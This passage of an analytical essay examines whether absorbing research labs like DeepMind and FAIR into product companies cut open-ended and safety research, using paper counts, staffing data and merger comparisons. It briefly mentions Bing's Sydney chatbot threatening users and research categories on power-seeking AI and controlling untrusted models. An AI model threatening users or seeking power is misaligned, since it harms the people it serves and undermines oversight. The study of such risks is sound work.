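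The count also misses much work on robotics and biology, because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" and "foundation model". It therefore can't show whether open-ended research in those fields declined. It is better suited to detecting secrecy. Google was moving people towards language models in these years, so if it really did publish fewer papers about them, it was probably keeping some back.

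Meta's count of 64 papers is implausibly low. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they exclude the company when comparing declines, so their study can't test whether FAIR published less. They did collect papers and research blog posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic. As a result, the study counts work from those two companies that it would not have counted from Google.

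The data have large gaps even for OpenAI. They omit its best-known paper on training language models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to almost 31,000.

A paper count also doesn't measure how much each paper reveals. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, the amount of training data or training time for several of their largest systems. A technical report that omits these details still counts as one paper, just as the original Transformer paper does.

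Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) have since published a peer-reviewed version of the study in *IEEE Access*, but its data also end in March 2025, a month before the Financial Times described DeepMind's embargo.

### Which safety topics companies chose

Safety and reliability were the subject of 17 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities', by fractional counting. Strauss and colleagues used a very broad definition, so the difference may not mean that product companies are more interested in safety than academics are. They searched for words such as "safety", "evaluation", "testing" and "trust", then had a language model decide which papers belonged and sort them into eight categories. One category, testing and evaluation, includes measuring what a model can do, so a new test of coding ability could count as safety research.

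The companies' safety papers were mostly about testing and alignment, and both topics grew quickly. However, the definition of alignment includes making a system functional and helpful, so it covers both a theory of how to supervise superhuman AI and a training method that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. The number of alignment papers can therefore stay steady while foundational research declines.

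Most of the testing took place before release. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to sort the testing papers, and the models classified only about 15 to 35 per cent as dealing substantively with AI products in use. This estimate is rough because the models left many of the papers unclassified.

Companies, by contrast, became less interested in research on bias, and Strauss and colleagues think that only academics now give it much attention. But companies do still check their models for bias. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, and found that discrimination and hate speech were a main safety concern throughout 2022 to 2025. A keyword in a model's documentation doesn't show how carefully anybody tested for bias, but companies may have turned it from a research subject into a routine check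 before release, as one would expect under product leaders.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on eight high-risk uses and problems of AI. Of all generative AI papers, not just those on safety, these made up only 4 per cent of the companies' (67 of 1,527) and 6 per cent of the universities' (217 of 3,578). Many of the papers about medicine or finance had nothing to do with safety.

| Area | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
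|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

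The share of papers about accuracy was twice as large at companies as at universities, but the share about misinformation was only about a third as large. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a product leader has a reason to pay for research on accuracy. A company gains much less by publishing evidence that its model helps people spread lies. The paper counts are small and depend on the search keywords. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could easily have missed a paper about diagnosing cancer.

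No paper in the sample covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. At the top conferences, Chalkidis and Søgaard found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of human abilities through reliance on AI. Universities have neglected these subjects as much as companies have, so reorganisation inside companies can't be the whole explanation. But Chalkidis and Søgaard also think academics increasingly follow the industry's lead. If so, universities will also change topics when companies do, and comparing the two will understate the effect of absorption.

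Safety research has also grown across the whole field, so a company's rising count means little on its own. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers and found that safety's share grew from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard, whose keywords include hate speech and factual errors, put the share at about 9 per cent in 2022 and 12 per cent in 2025. If a lab doubled its safety share, that share would have grown much more slowly than the field's by Silva's measure but faster by Chalkidis and Søgaard's, though the two periods differ slightly.

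OpenAI's topics changed without an acquisition. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of the words in OpenAI's publications, found that policy was prominent in the late 2010s, safety and risk by the early 2020s, and alignment more recently. Ethics stayed marginal. A shift towards alignment at DeepMind would therefore be weak evidence of absorption. Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' choice of topics to commercial incentives and to a belief that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Only the commercial incentives should get stronger when product leaders take over a lab.

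### Safety papers and company incentives

Delaney and colleagues studied 80 safety papers, far fewer than Strauss's group did, but sorted them into narrower categories. They used a language model only to check their own choices.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
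| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal workings. Delaney and colleagues give the number of papers on it as 17 in one place, but their categories add up to 80 only if the number is 19. Anthropic wrote 12 of these papers. Robustness means performing acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs, and unlearning means deliberately making a model worse at dangerous tasks. Control means limiting the harm a model could do even if its goals turned out to be wrong.

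Companies have clear commercial reasons to work on robustness. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot, using the name Sydney, threatened users. A more reliable system can also help a company enter markets such as surgery and driverless cars, where regulators will want proof that the system works. But a paper about defending a model can help people who want to attack it, so Delaney and colleagues think companies may do considerably more of this work than they publish.

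Safety evaluations help companies satisfy regulators and reassure customers, so a company that designs its own test may be tempted to make it easy to pass. Paying an outside firm to write the test only partly solves this, because the firm may want to be hired again. A growing number of evaluation papers could therefore reflect better safety work or just a greater need for favourable results.

The commercial case for research on power-seeking is much weaker. A power-seeking AI system gathers money, access or influence because these would help with almost any goal. A company that sells an AI agent to manage a supply chain wants it to make long plans and pursue them persistently. Delaney and colleagues point out that these same tendencies worry researchers, so some remedies would make the product less useful.

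Companies have less incentive to do interpretability research. Most customers will never see the results, and good tools might encourage governments to require their use. But the research attracts talented staff and may eventually help companies build better models. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's large share could reflect its own history and values. If so, interpretability, the second-largest category, depended heavily on one company's preferences, and product leaders elsewhere might not have funded so much of it.

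The study pools 31 months of papers, so it can't show whether DeepMind's topics changed after the merger. It is more useful as a forecast of what research a product leader would keep, although by 2026 it looked rather too pessimistic about model organisms. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were offering projects on model organisms and control at MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers.

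Supervising a newcomer takes far fewer resources than assigning a full-time team, so these projects don't prove that the companies made the subjects a priority. A count based on first authors would usually miss these papers, because the newcomer is likely to be the first author and may not list a company affiliation.

### Safety papers up to May 2026

The same index has more recent counts. It builds on Zach Stein-Perlman's collection of research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. The data from Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, run to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended them to the end of May 2026.

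| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Google DeepMind's count fell in both years after the merger, but the numbers are so small that this is weak evidence for the absorption account. If papers appeared at random around a steady average, a lab that typically published 11 a year would quite often have 13 in one year and 9 in another. The embargo could also have delayed a couple of papers from 2025 to 2026. At the pace of the first five months of 2026, Google DeepMind would publish about 17 safety papers that year, more than in any of the previous three. That projection is rough because papers don't appear evenly through the year.

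Meta's fall from five papers to one coincides with its reorganisations of FAIR in 2025. The numbers are so small that one productive group leaving would be enough to explain the fall. Meta published three more papers in the first five months of 2026, after introducing the additional review.

Google DeepMind published 13 of the 22 papers from the three leading companies in 2023 (59 per cent), but only 9 of 38 (24 per cent) in 2025. It lost its lead mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI more than tripled their combined output, from 9 papers to 29. Absorption may have stopped Google DeepMind from growing in the same way, or Anthropic, a much younger company, may have been expanding its research staff faster.

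### Comparing a reorganised lab with others

A difference-in-differences analysis is the obvious way to make such comparisons, but late papers and badly chosen comparison labs can distort it.

Suppose a lab publishes 200 papers in the year before a merger and 150 in the year after, a fall of 25 per cent. Over the same period, the output of comparison labs falls by 10 per cent, from 400 papers to 360. The merged lab's output therefore falls by 15 percentage points more than theirs. If its output had fallen by only 10 per cent, it would have published 180 papers, 30 more than it did.

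Suppose that 20 of those 30 papers are finished and waiting for an embargo to end. The lab then produced 170 papers, 15 per cent fewer than before, and the gap shrinks to 5 percentage points. Two-thirds of the apparent effect was a delay, which a researcher who collected the data a year too early would have mistaken for lost research.

The comparison can also mislead because researchers may leave the merged lab for the other labs. If they write 20 of the other labs' 360 papers, those labs would have published only 340 without them, a fall of 15 per cent. And if the merged lab's output was already falling by 5 points a year more than the others' before the merger, the merger can't have caused that part of the gap.

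| What is true | Change at the merged lab | Change at the others | Gap due to the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction is needed | −25% | −10% | 15 points |
| 20 of the lab's papers are only late | −15% | −10% | 5 points |
| Former staff wrote 20 of the others' papers | −25% | −15% | 10 points |
| The lab was already falling 5 points a year faster | −25% | −10% | 10 points |

If 20 papers are late and former staff wrote another 20 elsewhere, both sides fall by 15 per cent, so the gap disappears. Both problems are likely in AI, where a lab can delay papers with an embargo and competitors can hire its researchers.

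The method also assumes that the labs would have followed similar paths without the merger, which is doubtful for safety papers. If Google DeepMind had matched the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI after 2023, it would have published about 42 safety papers in 2025 instead of 9. Attributing the gap of 33 papers to the merger is implausible because the lab had never published close to 42 in a year.

### What happened to inventors after acquisitions

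Economists and management researchers have studied acquisitions more in other industries, where they can follow individual inventors through patents. *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core* (Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick, 2006) found that inventors at acquired pharmaceutical companies generally became less productive when the buyer integrated their company into its own organisation. Productivity fell most among inventors who lost the most status and centrality among their colleagues.

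In *The Impact of Acquisitions on the Productivity of Inventors at Semiconductor Firms*, Kapoor and Lim (2007) compared inventors at acquired companies with inventors at companies that had not been acquired. They found that the acquired inventors were less productive afterwards, and considered weaker incentives and disrupted working routines as explanations. Their comparison group makes this better evidence than the fall in acquired scientists' papers that Arora and colleagues found after 1997, which might have happened without an acquisition.

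These studies suggest that integration matters more than the sale. If so, the damage at DeepMind should have begun with its 2023 merger with Google Brain rather than Google's purchase in 2014. DeepMind's impressive record between those years fits this. The studies also suggest that losses would differ between people. Google Brain's researchers joined a unit under DeepMind's leader, so they might have lost more standing than DeepMind's own staff, while specialists in language models may have gained standing.

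However, patents are a less reliable guide to AI research than to drug research. A drug company usually needs to patent a discovery to profit from it, so a fall in patents probably means fewer discoveries. An AI lab can profit from a training method without patenting or publishing it, so its researchers could be as productive as ever while outsiders see hardly any of their work.

### What a study of AI labs would need

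A good study would track people instead of company names. It would list everyone who published from DeepMind or Google Brain in, say, 2021 and 2022, and follow their later papers even if they changed employers. This would avoid OpenAlex's trouble with the name "Google DeepMind" and distinguish researchers who stayed and published less from those who took their work elsewhere.

Each researcher would need a match in the same field at a similar career stage. Microsoft Research is the best source of matches from industry, at least for the years before Microsoft moved AI Frontiers in September 2026. University researchers are useful for comparing the number of papers, but less useful for comparing topics if academics follow the companies' choice of topics. Anthropic and OpenAI are poor sources of matches because they recruit from the labs under study and have grown quickly.

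ChatGPT came out so soon before the merger that dates alone can't separate the effects of the two events, even in a comparison of well-matched researchers. Grouping the papers by subject would help. Suppose language model papers fall by 30 per cent at the merged lab and 20 per cent elsewhere, while biology papers fall by 15 per cent at the lab and stay level elsewhere. Fear of competitors can't easily explain the fall in biology papers. It would be more likely that managers had moved people or computing power to the flagship model.

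The study would also have to measure foundational alignment research directly, because none of the existing categories does. Two readers who don't know which lab wrote each safety paper, or when, could classify it as foundational or product-facing and report how often they disagreed. They would need to read some papers in full, since an abstract may not show whether a method is meant for next month's model or for systems that don't exist yet.

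Researchers should record when each paper first became public and, where possible, the newest model it tested. They should also wait at least a year after the last period they examine, so that papers under a six-month embargo have time to appear. Enough time has passed to study the first two years after the 2023 merger properly, but it is too early to judge Meta's 2025 reorganisations.

The hardest problem is that so few labs have been through a merger like this, and more papers won't solve it. Researchers could check how unusual Google DeepMind's change was by calculating the same gap for each comparison lab as if it had also merged in April 2023. With ten comparison labs, the clearest possible result is that Google DeepMind's gap is the largest of the eleven, which would happen by chance one time in eleven even if the merger had no effect.

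## Whether researchers leave or are reassigned

Staffing records avoid some of the problems with publication counts. A researcher who changes jobs usually updates a public profile fairly soon, whereas a paper can take a year or more to appear. These records can also help explain why a lab stops working on a topic. Researchers who quit may continue their work elsewhere, but if a manager moves them to the flagship model, the work will probably stop even though nobody has left the lab.

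### FAIR from 2022 to 2026

Many researchers left when Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs in June 2022, according to Goldman. Those who stayed built Llama, but more than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors left within six months. Two of the researchers who left after a fight over computing power founded the French company Mistral, and Armand Joulin, a research director at FAIR, went to Apple.

The Llama authors left before Meta grouped FAIR with its generative AI product team in January 2024, so that reorganisation can't have caused their departures. FAIR's move to Reality Labs might have contributed, but the authors had also just shown the industry that they could build a leading language model, which must have brought them many job offers.

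A former FAIR leader called the 2024 reorganisation a "blow". FAIR had built the first two versions of Llama before a team in the product group took over the work. Anyone at FAIR who wanted to keep building Meta's main language model then had a good reason to transfer.

Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, announced her resignation in April 2025, and LeCun filled in. Meta then chose Robert Fergus, who had helped start the lab before working at Alphabet, to lead it, according to TipRanks, which cites Bloomberg. That summer Meta placed FAIR under Superintelligence Labs, and LeCun began reporting to Alexandr Wang. FAIR was to remain the company's main research hub and develop ideas for later use in larger models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. A small group called TBD Lab would work on the large models. This resembled the division of labour LeCun had defended in April,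 but Wang now ran both sides.

In October 2025 Meta set out to cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation. Nusca (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*, reports that the cuts affected FAIR and the teams for AI products and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, which kept hiring. Wang told staff that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". LeCun left the company later that year.

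Lucent cut Bell Labs when its revenue collapsed, but a shortage of money is a poor explanation for Meta's cuts to FAIR, because Meta had promised up to $72 billion of AI investment for that year. Product teams lost jobs too, so Meta wasn't simply favoring products over research. It protected the people building its largest models and almost nobody else, which fits the competition account at least as well as the absorption account.

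FAIR's size in 2026 is uncertain. It had about 1,000 employees in early 2025. The 600 cuts would have left about 400 people if all of them came from FAIR, or about 800 if a third did, not counting resignations and new hires. Its leadership is also unclear. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reports that Meta appointed Dawn Song vice-president of AI research in June 2026. That sounds like Pineau's old job, but it doesn't establish that Song runs FAIR or that Fergus has stopped running it. Song's interest in "economically valuable" agents suggests that her agenda is closer to Meta's products than LeCun's was.

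The evidence on FAIR's output is also thin. In July 2026, Meta's *Reimagining Independence* described how the University of Pittsburgh was using SAM and DINO, two families of image models, in robots that help disabled people. Both families originated at FAIR before Superintelligence Labs existed, so the post shows that the lab's earlier work is still useful, but it doesn't show that the lab is producing much new work. In October, Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced an interview with Zuckerberg and Wang as covering Meta's decision to carry out a "complete talent reboot". If that description is accurate, FAIR in 2026 may have little in common with the lab that built Llama.

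### DeepMind's change of leadership

On 5 August 2026, Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, and Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Hassabis continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left with Dean and Ghemawat to start a new company, Discovery Loop. Google announced the changes on the same day but told Axios they were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

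Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the change at the top doesn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Cai reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Kavukcuoglu had overseen the development of Google's models for more than a year. In 2025 Pichai had also made him Google's chief AI architect, responsible for building Gemini into the company's products. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in California, and some London leaders lost influence over Gemini.

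If Peers and Cai are right, the new title confirmed an arrangement that was at least a year old. Measuring the effect of the change by comparing departures before and after August 2026 would therefore use too late a start date.

A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy and separate leadership, and that power was not moving to California. Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. But one DeepMind engineer called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

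The day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that daily work would stay the same but that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Google also moved about 90 people who work on AI responsibility into its global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). These moves reduced DeepMind's organisational independence but did not necessarily change what its scientists study.

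The departures may matter more to the scientists. Three people told Cai that staff under some of the departing leaders had rare freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately explain what would happen to those leaders' teams or projects. Open-ended research at DeepMind may therefore have depended partly on a few senior people who could protect it, much as publication at Microsoft Research and DeepMind depended on goodwill. A project can lose that protection when one of those people resigns, even if no product manager has taken an interest in it.

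Limited computing power could also put pressure on researchers. Leaders in Google's cloud business expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over the company's scarce AI chips. If DeepMind gives up chips as a result, researchers on the least urgent projects will probably lose theirs first, but the two sides may instead resolve their disputes by planning ahead.

### Zeki's count of arrivals and departures

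The broadest staffing data come from Tom Hurd's company, Zeki Data. In August 2026 it compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies. It included roles such as research scientist and machine learning engineer but left out managers, executives and interns, so the data would miss the departure of an executive like Pineau. Zeki has advertised its collection as the most accurate of its kind ever created (Zeki Data, 2025), but it sells access to the data, which makes its work hard for outsiders to check.

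Zeki found that about 12 people joined DeepMind for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan. DeepMind was still gaining staff, but the ratio could have fallen because more people left or because it hired fewer. For example, suppose a lab hires 120 people and loses 10. The ratio falls from 12 to two if the lab loses 60 people instead, or if it still loses 10 but hires only 20.

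The starting date is also a problem because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, at the beginning of that second quarter. If Brain's researchers changed the employer on their profiles to Google DeepMind and Zeki counted them as arrivals, the merger inflated the ratio of 12, and the later fall partly reflects the end of the merger.

Older figures give some reason to doubt the ratio of 12 hires per departure. The investment firm SignalFire found that 78 per cent of DeepMind's hires were still there after two years, according to *#2 AI Labs*. That is a loss of about 12 per cent a year (0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.78). If DeepMind's whole staff had been leaving at that rate in 2023, a ratio of 12 would mean hiring about 12 × 12 = 144 per cent of its staff in a year. It seems likelier that departures were unusually rare that quarter or that Zeki included people from Google Brain.

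The table compares DeepMind with its competitors. Zeki's ratios are for 2025, except DeepMind's. Zeki's growth rates for research and engineering staff are annual averages since 2022. SignalFire published its retention figures in 2025.

| Company | People joining for each one leaving | Annual staff growth | Hires who stay two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
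| Meta | 3 | not given | 64% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 80% |

A company that doubles its staff every year will have many more arrivals than departures even if its staff are unhappy. OpenAI's ratio of arrivals to departures was almost twice Meta's in 2025, though their retention rates for new hires were nearly the same. DeepMind's retention rate was almost as high as Anthropic's, more than two years after ChatGPT's release and about two years after the merger. This counts against the view that absorption quickly drives people out. However, SignalFire's figures are too early to include the departures of 2026, and they cover recent hires rather than the veterans who joined for the old research culture.

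SignalFire also found that engineers were almost 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the other way, as Fortune (2025) reports. The ratio for OpenAI was eight to one. Lab size could explain part of this. If one lab has five times as many engineers as another and each loses 1 per cent of them to the other, five people will move to the smaller lab for each one who moves back. OpenAI's ratio was close to DeepMind's even though no larger company has absorbed OpenAI, which suggests that much of the flow was due to Anthropic's appeal and not to anything Google had done.

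DeepMind has become less dominant in Europe. Its share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, while Anthropic and Mistral gained the most. DeepMind may not have cut its own hiring, since its share could fall this far if competitors opened offices and recruited heavily. Either way, it is no longer the obvious choice for a young researcher in London or Paris.

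Hurd pointed out that the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules. It also coincided with many other things, including the rise of Anthropic, and his data on where people work don't show why they moved.

### The AlphaFold team

AlphaFold is a better test of reassignment because it was DeepMind's best-known example of open-ended research. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had moved to other work over the previous year. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the newspaper based this on an analysis of job moves and on people who knew about them. DeepMind confirmed the moves. Some researchers had gone to Gemini projects, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs.

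Only the transfers to Gemini clearly moved researchers towards Google's main product. Work on enzymes and genomics is still biology, and a fusion reactor is further from the market than almost anything else a software company could work on. Isomorphic has a commercial purpose, but it develops drugs and would have reason to employ protein experts even if Gemini did not exist.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science team, told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, but that it "has evolved". The lab now also builds systems based on Gemini to help scientists and eventually automate some of their work, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. DeepMind has changed how it does science as well as how much it does. A biologist who once built a specialised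 system for one problem may now work on improving the company's general model at biology, which is both research and product development.

John Jumper's last months at Google are the strongest evidence for the absorption account. He shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold in 2024. Early in 2026, he and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, joined Code Strike, an internal team Google had created to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and Alexander Pritzel, a third member of the AlphaFold group, followed. It isn't clear whether Google ordered Jumper to work on coding or he volunteered, but in either case a leading researcher on protein structure moved to coding because a Google product had fallen behind.

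Structural biologists were less worried about the end of the AlphaFold team. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School told Scientific American that she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" John Moult, who co-founded the contest in which AlphaFold proved its ability, was not surprised. He thought DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test of success, passed it and moved on. DeepMind said that many of the staff moves had happened more than a year earlier, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

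A lab that kept every team together after it succeeded would have nobody free for new problems. But Moult listed questions that remain open, such as how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them as they change. A university department would probably have let some of the team continue with these. DeepMind's decision to stop suggests it chose problems partly by whether they offered a public win, and it seems to have done this since AlphaFold began in 2018, long before the merger.

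Zeki's figures appear to conflict with those of the Financial Times. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors (45 per cent) had left DeepMind, whereas the newspaper found that nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors on the AlphaFold papers had left. The newspaper's count included more than one paper and excluded part-timers. Zeki may also have counted moves to Isomorphic as departures from DeepMind, while the newspaper listed them separately.

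Reassignment did more than resignation to break up the AlphaFold team. The group shrank from 29 people to 16 in the five years after the paper came out in 2021, losing about 11 per cent of its remaining members each year. That is close to the 12 per cent a year implied by SignalFire's figures for DeepMind's hires. The AlphaFold authors therefore seem to have left at roughly the lab's ordinary rate, although a cluster of famous members left at the end of the period.

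### Pay, shares and falling behind

DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the 2026 departures that had little to do with academic freedom. Competitors offered a great deal of cash, and OpenAI and Anthropic could also offer pre-IPO shares, which might rise much faster than shares in a company as large as Google. Google paid some people large retention bonuses, but one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people burn out. Some employees resigned over a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, which was a dispute about how Google uses its models, not about what researchers may study.

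Many were also tired of Google losing to its competitors. Gemini briefly led in November 2025 and then fell behind again, and Google missed several release dates for the next large version. Researchers who think the most important years in AI are coming will want to spend them at whichever lab is ahead. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* adds that researchers consider access to computing power and whether they trust a company's leaders to use AI responsibly.

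Noam Shazeer's departure from Google is hard to blame on absorption. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him back with part of his start-up's team. He was already central to the product effort, as one of the leaders of Gemini, when he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch delayed leaving until the company had launched its new models and its assistant, Muse. Researchers can stay on for a product launch and then leave for reasons that may have nothing to do with a reorganisation.

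The destinations of people who left DeepMind suggest that research freedom doesn't fully explain their departures. Over the 12 months to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Meta had just cut FAIR and added a review of its papers, so it would be a strange choice for someone who mainly wanted to do open-ended research and publish it. It is also a public company, so it could not offer shares before a flotation. Money is the obvious explanation for much of that 21 per cent. The moves to Anthropic are harder to interpret because it could offer both valuable shares and the freedom Nicholas Carlini wanted to publish safety research.

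Data on where the other 40 per cent went would help. If many of them took lower-paid university jobs, as physicists from Bell Labs did in the 1990s, they would have given up money for freedom. If nearly all joined other companies, the case for absorption would be weaker.

In Zeki's data, specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left DeepMind over the year, but only 15.6 per cent of those who joined. Zeki described this as a net loss, but DeepMind would lose specialists overall only if fewer than about 1.2 people joined for each one who left. With two arrivals for each departure, DeepMind loses about 19 of these specialists and gains about 31 for every 100 people who leave, so their number rises even if their share of the staff falls.

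Meanwhile, DeepMind's hiring shifted toward robotics and machine learning for science. If product leaders were replacing all other research with work on Gemini, it should have shifted away from these fields. Google sells models for robots, so it may see robotics as a future product, but machine learning for science has no comparable link to the Gemini app.

The high proportion of language model specialists among the leavers fits the economic model of directed research, in which they would lose their freedom first. But competitors also most want to hire these specialists, so the proportion would be high even if nobody's freedom had changed. The reassignments at DeepMind are better evidence of absorption than the departures, because only Google decides who works on Gemini, while its competitors strongly influence who resigns.

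### Whether the research continues elsewhere

Some of the most prominent researchers who left have raised large sums to pursue their own ideas. LeCun's new company is pursuing the research he had wanted FAIR to concentrate on. David Silver spent nearly 13 years at DeepMind and led its work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. DeepMind used this method in AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. In 2026 he founded Ineffable Intelligence in London and raised $1.1 billion in its first round of funding, at a valuation of $5.1 billion.

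Silver raised $1.1 billion for his new company, slightly more than Reid Hoffman had once pledged towards making all of DeepMind independent. Scientists with his reputation can now pursue an unfashionable idea without a large company's support, at least while investors are this generous. But OpenAI expected to lose roughly that much per month in 2026. If Silver's research needs computing power on that scale, he will have to raise more money or sell something, and his investors may then put him under the same pressure as a product leader would.

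Researchers who leave can also continue their agenda without publishing as openly. Mistral's founders had worked on Llama, whose published design helped other researchers. But their company's transparency score fell steeply in 2025, though perhaps partly because it submitted no report. LeCun has argued for years that scientists must publish, so his company will probably be more open than most. Silver's investors have less reason to want competitors to read the ideas they paid for.

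Famous founders can keep a research group together by taking colleagues with them. Hurd told Nolan that an unusually large number of people had left DeepMind to start companies and brought some of their friends. Far fewer of the people who lost their jobs at FAIR in October 2025 can do this. A specialist in a small field with no obvious market may find a university post with much less computing power, but otherwise has to change subject. Neither Zeki nor SignalFire tracks what people study after they move, so nobody knows how common it is to change subject.

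AlphaFold's research will probably continue even though its team has scattered. In 2024 DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and let academics use the trained model. Independent groups have since built their own versions, and Moult doubts that the end of the team will slow them. If DeepMind had kept AlphaFold to itself, those groups would have had to reconstruct it first, and the people who knew how it worked would have been busy with Gemini or bound by confidentiality agreements at another company.

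## What happens to alignment and safety teams

Independent groups can continue AlphaFold's research because DeepMind released its code. They would find it harder to continue an alignment team's work, because the experiments often need models that the company keeps private. If a company lets such a team shrink after a reorganisation, some of its work will stop.

A team can decline and still appear on the organisation chart. A better way to tell whether it has lasted is to check, two years after a reorganisation, whether it still has its people, research questions, computing power and public output. Two years is long enough for old projects to end and for embargoed papers to appear. A team may keep some of these four things and lose others. For example, a company may keep all of the team's people but have them test the next release instead of pursuing the questions they joined to answer.

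A team may also fail for reasons unrelated to the reorganisation. OpenAI and Anthropic are useful comparisons because no larger company has absorbed them.

### DeepMind's alignment team after the merger

DeepMind has had a team working on AGI safety since 2016. By 2022 it had two, with Rohin Shah leading Alignment and Geoffrey Irving leading Scalable Alignment. These later became the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah now leads. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, so the two-year test falls in April 2025.

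The team had grown by then. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reported that it grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling in size (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9). Shah estimated that it had 30 to 50 people in 2024, depending on who is counted, which implies roughly 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. Some of the new members may have come from Google Brain, and Shah admitted drawing the team's boundary somewhat arbitrarily, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a decline.

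It may have grown more slowly since. In December 2025 DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for the 80,000 Hours podcast. DeepMind may also keep some researchers through noncompete clauses. Fortune reported in 2025 that the company was enforcing clauses that barred some of them from joining a rival for six to 12 months.

The team kept most of its freedom to choose projects after the merger, and product leaders apparently took over very little of the choice. In 2022 a member of the Alignment team could start a project by convincing a manager that it would reduce the risk from AI and finding enough collaborators. Shah described almost the same rule in early 2025, although managers assigned more of the work on dangerous capabilities. He guessed that his own views determined about half of the team's priorities.

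The topics changed more than the method of choosing them.

| Topic | Before the merger | 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
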